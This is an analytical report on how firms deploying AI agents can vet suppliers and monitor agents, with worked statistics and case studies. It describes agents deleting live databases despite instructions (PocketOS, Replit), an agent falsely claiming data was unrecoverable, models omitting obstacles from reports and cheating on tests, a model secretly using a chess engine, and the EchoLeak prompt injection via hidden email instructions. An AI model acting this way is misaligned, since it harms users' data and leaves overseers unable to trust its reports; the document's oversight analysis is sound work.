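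The developer's name is somewhat informative, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven models with the lowest cheating rates. But Claude Opus 5 cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon, so a buyer who looked only at the developer would sometimes choose the worse model.

Part of the spread among Google's models may reflect progress, because Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation than the Gemini 4 models. That progress doesn't help a buyer whose provider still uses the older model. The intake provider could switch from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money and still state truthfully that its product runs on Google's models. An approval would be more useful if it named the model and version and expired when the provider changed either.

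It would also have to specify the risk. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of resistance to prompt injection, but they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI models. A firm whose visitors upload documents might reasonably give more weight to prompt injection.

The cheating test covers only 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, for example, but the plausible range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance could explain much of its lead over Gemini 4 Neon, though not the gap between Google's best and worst models. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret so that they stay out of training data, which also makes them harder for outsiders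 to check.

Cheating in tests is difficult to count. Researchers usually rely on people or AI models to spot it, but Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds detectable shortcuts into the tasks, so that software can record when an agent takes one. UK AISI used an AI monitor to find cheating in its hacking exercises and treats the rates it found as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its review of past test records may have missed cases. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

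How often a model appears to misbehave can also depend heavily on its instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had OpenAI's Astra play chess against a strong program, with a prompt that described the task as a test of "your ability". Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. Hoang thought the phrase was ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability. When Hoang added a definition that required the model to rely on its own thinking, Astra used the engine in none of five games and lost.

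Five games are too few to establish a rate, and clear instructions don't always work. In Kouremetis's exercises, stricter warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more under some of them.

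## What monitoring an agent's conduct reveals

By monitoring its own intake agent, the law firm can see what it does with real visitors under the firm's instructions and permissions, whereas a certificate or test result describes an agent that someone else set up. How much the firm learns, and whether it learns in time, depends on how it combines records, approvals, alerts, samples and the power to stop the agent.

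### From the log to the stop button

Every other check on an agent's conduct depends on logs. A good log records when the agent emailed a visitor, which files it had opened and which version of the model was running. Logging doesn't prevent anything by itself, because the email has already been sent when the entry is made. The most reliable entries come from the systems the agent acts on, such as the firm's email server, because agents sometimes misreport their own work.

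Even an accurate log can omit the legal authority for an agent's actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or under what legal authority it acted. If the intake agent had permission to send email, the log would show a permitted action, although no lawyer had accepted the case. The firm could fix this by linking each letter in the log to a lawyer's decision, which would make letters without one easy to find. Logs also cover only the agents a firm knows about, and Blycha and colleagues believe that people in most organisations already use unapproved agents.

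Approval before an act can prevent harm, provided that the software holds the act until someone decides and that person is able to judge it. Utah is considering a definition of adequate approval for medical AI, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises. In "meaningful review", a licensed clinician evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and can change or reject it. Five practices would not count:

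- checking only a sample;
- reviewing a decision that the patient has already received;
- verifying merely that the software worked or that every box on a form has an entry;
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information.

The state posted this draft on November 24 for its 2027 legislative session and is still asking for comments. Under the draft's standard, a law firm that gave a lawyer ten minutes to block each letter would not have a meaningful approval step, because the letter would go out if the lawyer did nothing. Even a proper approval step catches only what the reviewer can see. A lawyer who reads a draft letter can tell that nobody has accepted the case, but not that the agent has also copied the visitor's documents to an outside service.

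An automated alert prevents harm if it blocks the act, but only detects harm if it sends someone a message. The firm's email system could block any engagement letter unless the case file contained a lawyer's decision. That rule would work equally well however many letters the firm sent, but it would catch only the fault its author had thought of.

Other faults, such as promising too much in a letter, are matters of judgement. A second AI model can look for these, but it will raise false alarms. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of bad letters and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If 20 letters in 10,000 are bad, it flags 18 of them along with about 200 good ones. A lawyer then has about 218 letters to read instead of 10,000, but more than nine in ten alerts are false, and the lawyer may start to dismiss them.

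Reviewing a sample of letters afterwards comes too late for the visitors whose letters are in the sample, but it can protect later visitors and reveal problems that nobody had written a rule for.

Stopping the agent prevents its next act, and the firm can sometimes reverse the last one. Both help more the sooner they happen. If the June update made the agent send five unapproved letters a day, an alert that stopped it after the first would leave the firm with one visitor to call. A weekly review could leave it with 35. Some products can also contain an agent from outside. Blycha and colleagues mention an NVIDIA platform that runs each agent in an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine any agent that tries to leave. Quarantine would not recall letters already sent.

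### Which unit to watch

Whoever monitors an agent has to decide what counts as one agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7, and uses small Qwen agents to probe nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude agent that authorised one of the connections.

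The paper distinguishes two kinds of identity an investigator might want to establish. "Thin" identity connects each act to a responsible human. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another as lasting entities with coherent goals, so that the law could reward or punish the right one. Supervising an agent mainly requires thin identity, since the law firm must answer for its intake system whichever copy sent the letter. But the firm still has to choose what its reviewers examine, which could be a model version, a running copy of the agent, a single session with a visitor, or the whole workflow from enquiry to letter.

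Suppose the firm's product uses three copies. The first summarises the enquiry and writes that the visitor wants the firm to act. The second searches for conflicts of interest, finds none and writes "clear to proceed". The third reads this as a decision to accept the case and sends the letter. A reviewer who saw only the first two sessions would find nothing wrong, and one who saw only the third would see a copy following the note it received. The mistake is obvious only to a reviewer who follows the enquiry from start to finish.

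Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small office vending machine for about a month. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A reviewer who looked at one sale might have seen a satisfied customer, but the business lost money over the month.

The workflow is therefore the best unit for finding unauthorised letters, but the model version is better for managing updates, because a new version can change every copy at once. The version also matters when the firm has to stop the agent, because switching off the copy that sent one bad letter achieves little if twenty others are running on the same faulty version.

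### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a lawyer reviews *n* letters and finds nothing wrong. If the agent's true fault rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean reviews the bound is about 3%, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. The firm would need about 3,000 clean reviews to lower it to 0.1%. The bound is an upper limit on the fault rate, not an estimate of it. An agent with 100 clean letters may have a fault rate far below 3%, but 100 letters are too few to show it.

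A firm that reviews only a sample faces a different problem, because it may never look at the faulty letter. If it reviews a random 5% of letters, it has a 5% chance of catching a single fault. If there are twenty faults, its chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

That would be enough to warn the firm that something was wrong. But on average the sample would contain only one of the twenty, and the firm would have to search the rest of its records to find the other visitors.

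Both calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every fault and that faults occur independently. A hundred letters from one bulk mailing could all contain the same mistake, so they are closer to one observation than to a hundred. The bound also assumes that the reviewed letters resemble those the agent will write later, and that no model update changes the agent.

Changing an AI agent's users can affect its conduct as much as changing its software. When Anthropic repeated its vending machine experiment with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", results in its own offices improved substantially. But Gardhouse and her co-authors report that at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

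### Utah's first AI prescriptions

In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the software selects a treatment. Oversight loosens in three stages, which the company describes in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

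| Stage | Who reviews, and when | What a record without faults would show |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Fault rate probably below 3% |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Fault rate probably below 0.6% |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Depends on the number reviewed; a fault with no visible effect has a 10% chance of review |

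ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different account, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. In both accounts, physicians can prevent a bad prescription in the first stage but can only discover it in later stages.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. In the first stage, the agreement rate is better evidence about the software than the absence of adverse events, because physicians would stop many of the prescriptions that might cause harm. But 100 patients give only a rough estimate of that rate. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

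It is also unclear whether 95% is the right target. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, and said that nobody knows. A lower standard is easier to defend for acne cream, where two careful doctors may prefer different treatments.

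Requiring no serious adverse events is strict, but 500 patients are too few to rule out rare ones. If the true rate were 0.6%, 100,000 patients would suffer about 600 such events. The average can also hide a problem in a small group. If 30 of the 500 patients had very dark skin and the reviewers found no faults among them, the fault rate for such patients could still be almost 10%.

The software's narrow permissions probably protect patients more than the 10% sample does. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the software can select only from treatments that people approved in advance. It can't prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne. The most harm it can do is therefore fairly limited, even if nobody reviews the case.

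Under Utah's draft law, the second and third stages would not include meaningful review. They could still go ahead under a temporary agreement with the state, and Nolla already has one. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla accepts full responsibility for monitoring the AI's activities. Its terms of service may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output.

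Nolla is both the provider and the deployer, so the company with the most to gain from a good result also organises the reviews. Its chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. The Gujarat factories' auditors had a similar conflict of interest, and the state could use a similar remedy here by having outside dermatologists repeat a random share of the reviews.

Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, also combines narrow permissions with staged review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company limited the AI to renewing 191 commonly prescribed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription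 Renewal Pilot Program*. Clean results would lower the bound to about 1.2% and then 0.3%. Tanner reported that a practitioner was still authorising every request in early November.

### How well people review

Reviewers miss things, especially when faults are rare. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

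A lawyer reading an agent's mostly correct letters is in a similar position. If the lawyer missed 30% of bad letters, the upper bound on the rate of bad letters after 100 clean reviews would rise from 3% to about 4.3%. The chance that a 5% sample would expose at least one of twenty faults would fall from 64% to about 51%.

Seeing the software's answer first makes reviewers more likely to repeat its mistakes. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. The study was small and used a purported AI, but the effect was large even for specialists doing their ordinary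 work.

There is less evidence about people who supervise agents. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that the users were careless. To measure how careful they were, one would need to know how many of the harmful requests they approved.

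Another Anthropic study from 2026 found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced some approvals with closer attention to work in progress. This can suit programming, where a developer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but the law firm can't take back a letter the visitor has already read.

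Fear of a lawsuit may also push reviewers to agree with the software. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept even a doubtful flag. The share fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A deployer that records its monitor's false alarms may therefore protect its reviewers from liability as well as inform them.

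### Does the law demand too much attention?

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary for Harvard's *Journal of Law & Technology*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin argues that laws on human oversight often require something people can't do. Rules such as those in the EU AI Act expect a person to step in when a system fails, but people who watch a reliable system stop paying close attention, so they are least prepared when it goes wrong. In Htin's view, a regulator that demands constant readiness is therefore "effectively mandating a breach of duty", and the blame for a badly designed system falls on whoever was supposed to be watching.

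Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. All 26 participants followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Htin also cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the pilots failed to monitor their engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

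These examples are persuasive about people who must notice a failure and react within seconds or minutes, but less so about an engagement letter, which can stay in the drafts folder until a lawyer is ready to read it. Htin also discusses an AI that finds tumours from patterns no doctor can see, so checking its answer may be impossible. Checking whether a lawyer has accepted a case is easy, although the mammogram study suggests that inattention can still affect approval.

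Htin would keep human oversight, but would treat a deployer as negligent if it assigned someone to oversee AI without designing the job around human limits. The software might display its uncertainty, and reviewers might practise on examples of its failures and, in some cases, record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Jurors may also value that last precaution. In a second study that Nonalgorithmic describes, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read a scan only after the AI flagged it, but only 53% did so if the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

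Utah's draft addresses blame more directly. It would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output was careful if the system had shown nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could rebut this presumption, which would not protect the hospital or the developer.

Deployers can also reply to Htin's argument by reducing how much attention oversight requires. If the law firm lets its agent draft letters but not send them, nobody has to watch for unauthorised letters at midnight. A rule in the email system could also block such letters. The lawyers could then concentrate on whether to take the case, which needs their judgement anyway.

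Automated checks can now take over part of the work, but not all of it. Anthropic tested a system that decides which of Claude Code's actions to block. The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the 17% figure has a wide margin of error, and results for coding may not carry over to client intake. The reply to Htin therefore works best for acts that a deployer can define in advance, such as sending a letter without a recorded decision. It is weaker for bad judgement within the agent's permissions, such as a letter that misdescribes the firm's fees.

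### Cost, small firms and privacy

Arbel and his co-authors warn that if people tried to control every decision an AI made, surveillance costs would far outweigh the value of using it. Htin assesses such costs with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

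Under the formula, reading every engagement letter is worthwhile in this invented example. If a lawyer's time costs $200 an hour and each letter takes three minutes, approval costs $10 per letter. If one letter in 1,000 would otherwise cause a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $50 per letter. A lawyer who caught only 70% of the bad letters would prevent $35 of that loss, which is more than the $10 cost of approval.

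A bank whose agent decides 50,000 card disputes a month and gets 0.2% of them wrong could reasonably have staff approve the large decisions and check a sample of the rest. Each review takes three minutes of staff time, which costs $1.50 at $30 an hour. Even if staff caught every error, approval would pay for itself only in disputes over more than $750. Approving every decision would take 2,500 hours a month, while checking a 5% sample would take 125. This calculation leaves out the distress of a customer who needed a $200 refund to pay the rent.

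Small deployers are in some ways better placed to supervise. If the law firm sends 40 engagement letters a month, one lawyer can read them all in two hours. But the firm would need more than six years to collect 3,000 clean reviews, and the provider would almost certainly change the model in that time, so the firm can check each letter much more easily than it can measure its agent's reliability. It may also have nobody who can write alert rules, so it depends on the provider's built-in ones.

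The provider could find rare faults sooner by combining records from all its customers, but those records may include confidential details that visitors have given each firm. Utah's agreement with Nolla shows how privacy can limit outside checking. Nolla may not sell or transfer patients' data, with exceptions such as transfers to pharmacies, technical suppliers and state-vetted auditors. It must remove identifying details from individual records before sharing them for outside validation, which is difficult when the main evidence for a prescription is a scan of the patient's face.

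The law firm could partly solve this by keeping different records for different lengths of time. It could delete the text of an unsuccessful enquiry once its professional duties allow, but keep an entry showing when the agent sent a letter, which version the agent ran on and which lawyer, if any, approved the letter. An auditor could then find every unapproved letter without reading what the visitors had said about their employers.

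## Which duty would have caught known agent failures

The law firm's unwanted letter is an invented example, and real failures are less clear-cut. Two of the six cases below involve coding agents that deleted databases. The others involve an office assistant, a cryptocurrency exchange's internal tool, an airline's chatbot and a newly released model. In each case it matters whether a careful buyer could have foreseen the risk, whether monitoring could have stopped the harm in time, and who was able to act.

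### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened on April 24, 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. An access token works like a password for software. The volume held the live customer database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

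The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's announcement on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data.

Nobody had requested this action, but excessive permissions made it possible. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed software to delete volumes. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project. He concedes that this option wasn't obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access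 than the work required.

Vetting Cursor might have raised some doubts. According to Crane, a Cursor employee had acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent deleted files and kept running commands even though the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". But switching to another coding agent would not have removed the token from the buyer's computers.

Vetting Railway would have helped more. Its documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes the backups stored with it, so a customer who read this would have had good reason to keep a copy elsewhere. But a duty to vet the AI agent's provider might not have led PocketOS to that page, because Railway only hosted the data.

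A review of the logs the next day would have come too late to stop the deletion. Requiring approval before each command could have stopped it if the reviewer had noticed the word "volumeDelete", perhaps after dozens of harmless commands. A rule that blocked deletions would have been more reliable.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. This "confession" is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards regardless of what produced the command. It is better evidence that the agent had instructions against destructive actions and that they didn't stop it. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that the systems an agent acts on must enforce the limits.

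PocketOS could have removed the token, Cursor could have blocked the command, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its dashboard, but not those made through its API, the interface through which other software sends commands. Within days, Railway added the delay to its API, which protected every customer.

But the delay covers only one way of losing data. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's science education business asked for the same kind of rescue after it had deleted data with a command inside its database. It was told that its situation was very different because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. An agent with access to a database could make the same mistake.

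### Replit: a freeze the customer couldn't enforce

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which also hosted his database. He had told the agent to change nothing more without his permission. It still deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

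The Replit case combines an unrequested action, a false report and a weakness in the product. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze held only if the agent obeyed his instruction. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company announced that it would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change code.

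Vetting seems more useful here than in the PocketOS case. A buyer could have asked whether the agent worked directly on live data and whether a customer could lock it out. The answer to either question would have exposed the risk without anyone having to predict the model's behavior. References and security certificates probably wouldn't have revealed it.

Lemkin was already supervising closely, working with the agent day after day and noticing its mistakes, but he could only object after it had acted. He could have prevented the deletion by using a product with a lock or by keeping real data out of the experiment. His supervision did help with the false report, because he tested the agent's claim instead of accepting it. If he had believed it, he might have abandoned data he could still recover.

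### EchoLeak: a flaw that outsiders found

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security showed that an outsider could make it leak internal information by sending an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could read the email as background and follow the instructions. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers before the researchers published it in June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

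EchoLeak was a case of planted instructions, although the product was also at fault for failing to contain them. Researchers had been warning about prompt injection since 2022, so a buyer could have known the general risk. But no ordinary questionnaire would have uncovered this attack route, and Microsoft would have passed almost any check of its finances, staff or security procedures.

Customers would also have struggled to catch it by monitoring. An employee's question would have looked normal, and approving Copilot's answer wouldn't have helped if the information had left by the time the answer appeared. A customer could have reduced the damage by limiting which files Copilot could read.

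Outside researchers and the provider's own engineers stopped EchoLeak. A buyer can't do that work for every product it uses, but it can ask whether a provider invites outsiders to look for flaws and how quickly it fixes them. This vetting gives some idea of how long the next flaw will last once somebody finds it, though it doesn't reveal the flaw itself.

### Binance: the victim's own tool

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's account of the five months before the theft:

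- In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected this, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his job and his colleagues.
- In September, they invited another engineer to interviews at a company that did not exist, and persuaded him to download a coding test containing malware.
- On October 20, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems.
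- On October 29, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script, and took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes.

Binance received an internal alert about the large transfers. But the attackers were still removing cryptocurrency nearly four hours after the first theft, according to *Binance*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. About $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted by November 3.

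Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reused credentials, needed no AI model. Segal is probably right that companies have paid too little attention to what an intruder can do with a company's own AI tools. But little is public about what the AI tool did in this case, and attackers who already controlled an engineer's computer might have found another way in.

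The theft is hard to place among the six kinds of failure because the tool may have worked as designed for someone who appeared to be an authorised employee. Wrong permissions are the closest match, and Segal also mentions an overly broad permission for deploying software.

A duty to choose a provider carefully would have offered little protection, because the tool was Binance's own. Even if it ran on another company's model, that company could not have known which of Binance's engineers should have access to the wallets.

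Review after the act had a better chance of preventing the loss here than in the other cases. Nine days passed between the attackers' use of the AI tool and the theft, so a check of the tool's records on October 21 could still have prevented it. But the reviewer would have had to recognise that an engineer's apparently normal session belonged to an intruder, which is difficult. An alert for any attempt to reach a wallet developer's computer would have been easier to act on.

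### Moffatt v. Air Canada: answering for a chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give the reduction after travel. He bought the tickets and applied, but the airline refused.

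In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page more than another.

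Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal considered whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and found that it had not. The tribunal did not examine how the airline had chosen the software or explain how much testing or monitoring would have been enough. The decision doesn't bind courts. It also concerned a chatbot that only gave information, whereas an AI agent might have issued the refund itself.

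Nobody established why the chatbot's answer was wrong. The cause could have been a fault in the product or outdated text that the airline had supplied. Good references for the supplier would have revealed little about either, but Air Canada could have checked the chatbot's answers on predictable topics such as refunds against its own fare rules. Reviewing a weekly sample of answers might also have found the error, too late to stop Moffatt's purchase but early enough for the airline to honour what it had told him.

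Companies that sell AI agents can make the same mistake as deployers. Fortune reported that in 2025 Cursor's customers complained of being logged out when they switched devices. An AI support bot called "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new login policy, which did not exist. A buyer who found this story while vetting Cursor would have learned something about how the company supervised its own AI, but little about whether the coding agent might delete a database.

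### GPT-6.2 Astra: the obstacle missing from the report

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. The models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the models, discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

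These were tests, not incidents, but the same could happen in ordinary work. Suppose the law firm's intake agent can't open the database of existing clients. It drafts the engagement letter anyway and tells the lawyer that the file is ready. The lawyer reads the letter, finds nothing wrong and approves it, although nobody has checked for a conflict of interest.

Vetting works unusually well in this case because the developer published the weakness. A firm that read the announcement could set its system to block any letter without a record of the conflict search. Knowing about the weakness would achieve little unless the firm acted on it.

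But the firm would have to read more than one result. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so a buyer who compared models only on cheating could choose it and never learn about the omissions. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, but a customer who uses the model through another provider's product can't assume that product includes similar instructions.

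Tests also may not reliably predict this model's behaviour. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the published rate could be too low.

### What famous failures leave out

These cases can't show how often each kind of failure happens, or which duty would prevent more failures. Crane and Lemkin both described their losses publicly, and an attack worth $6.3 billion was certain to make the news, but a business that loses a week of invoices may tell nobody. The AI Incident Database catalogues harm involving AI, and its summary of the PocketOS case came from news reports, so even a large collection like this will over-represent failures that journalists find interesting.

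Successes are even harder to find because they leave no incident to report. For example, a bank might reject a provider because its agent has no approval step, or a programmer might refuse an agent's request to delete a volume. Both duties may therefore work much more often than a list of disasters suggests.

Hindsight has the opposite effect, because it makes each duty look better than it would have at the time. Railway's sentence about backups stands out now, but in early April it was one of thousands in the documentation of one of PocketOS's suppliers. Likewise, October 20 is easy to pick out in Binance's records for someone who knows what happened on October 29.

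The legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured this effect in a 1995 experiment about whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of the participants who had to decide before any flood, 24% thought the city should pay. Among others who were told that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. A court that judges a deployer after a deletion is prone to the same bias. It would do better to ask what the deployer could have learned with reasonable effort, and how many other warnings the deployer had to deal with at the time.

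### Permissions belong to both duties

Narrow permissions would have prevented or limited the harm in most of these cases. They don't clearly belong to either duty, because a provider has to offer them, a deployer has to set them, and software has to enforce them each time the agent acts.

The choice of product determines which limits a customer can set. Lemkin couldn't lock a database if Replit had built no lock. Limiting a Railway token to one project restricts where an agent can act, but does less to restrict what it can do there. Crane wanted tokens that allowed only particular operations, such as changing a domain. A buyer who cares about permissions has to check for such options before signing.

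But a careful purchase doesn't set an agent's permissions correctly. PocketOS never gave its agent the Railway token. The agent could read files, and one of them contained the token, so its real permissions included anything it could do with the credentials it found. The deployer has to look for such credentials as well as check the settings page, and look again when someone adds a file, gives the agent a new task or changes the model.

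Deployers can use monitoring records to find permissions that are too wide. If an agent has used a token only for domains over six months, the deployer can replace it with one limited to domains.

Railway now recommends a connection designed for agents. It uses short-lived tokens, lets customers choose which projects an agent can reach, and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent using this connection can't "go rogue" is too strong. For example, an intake agent whose only tool was sending engagement letters could still send one to the wrong person.

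The table rates how well each control would probably deal with the six kinds of failure. The ratings are judgements based on these cases and the law firm example. The table omits *Moffatt* because the cause of the chatbot's error never became known.

| Kind of failure | Supplier vetting | Monitoring before the act | Review after the act | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the supplied product (Replit's missing lock) | Good for missing features, poor for hidden bugs | Good if the faulty software doesn't control the approval step | Can protect later customers | Good if another system enforces them |
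| Wrong permissions or configuration (PocketOS, probably Binance) | Shows which limits are available, not how the deployer will set them | Good if the reviewer understands the action | Usually late, though Binance had nine days | Remove the cause |
| Planted instructions (EchoLeak) | Shows the provider's general defences | Good for visible actions, poor for hidden leaks | Too late to recover leaked information | Limit what an attacker can reach |
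| Change after approval (a move to GPT-6.2 Astra) | Can secure notice and test results | Good if the deployer retests before the change | Finds new problems after some harm | Still hold if the model can't alter them |
| Unrequested action (PocketOS, Replit) | Shows average tendencies at best | Good if the software holds the act until someone decides | Too late unless someone can reverse the act | Very good for actions the task never needs |
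| False or incomplete report (Replit, GPT-6.2 Astra) | Good if the developer publishes relevant tests | Poor if the reviewer relies on the report | Good if the reviewer has independent records | Little help with the report itself |

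## Arguments for placing the duty on choice, on conduct or on both

One argument for legally requiring both supplier vetting and conduct monitoring is that each can catch failures the other misses. But both cost money, and a small firm that has to do both may do both badly. Supporters of each duty also give other arguments, which vary in strength.

### The case for a duty of selection

The argument for asking deployers only to choose carefully has four premises:

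1. The model developer and the provider control the agent's dispositions.
2. Most deployers can't assess an agent's behaviour.
3. One good audit can serve thousands of buyers.
4. A finite checklist tells a deployer when it has done enough.

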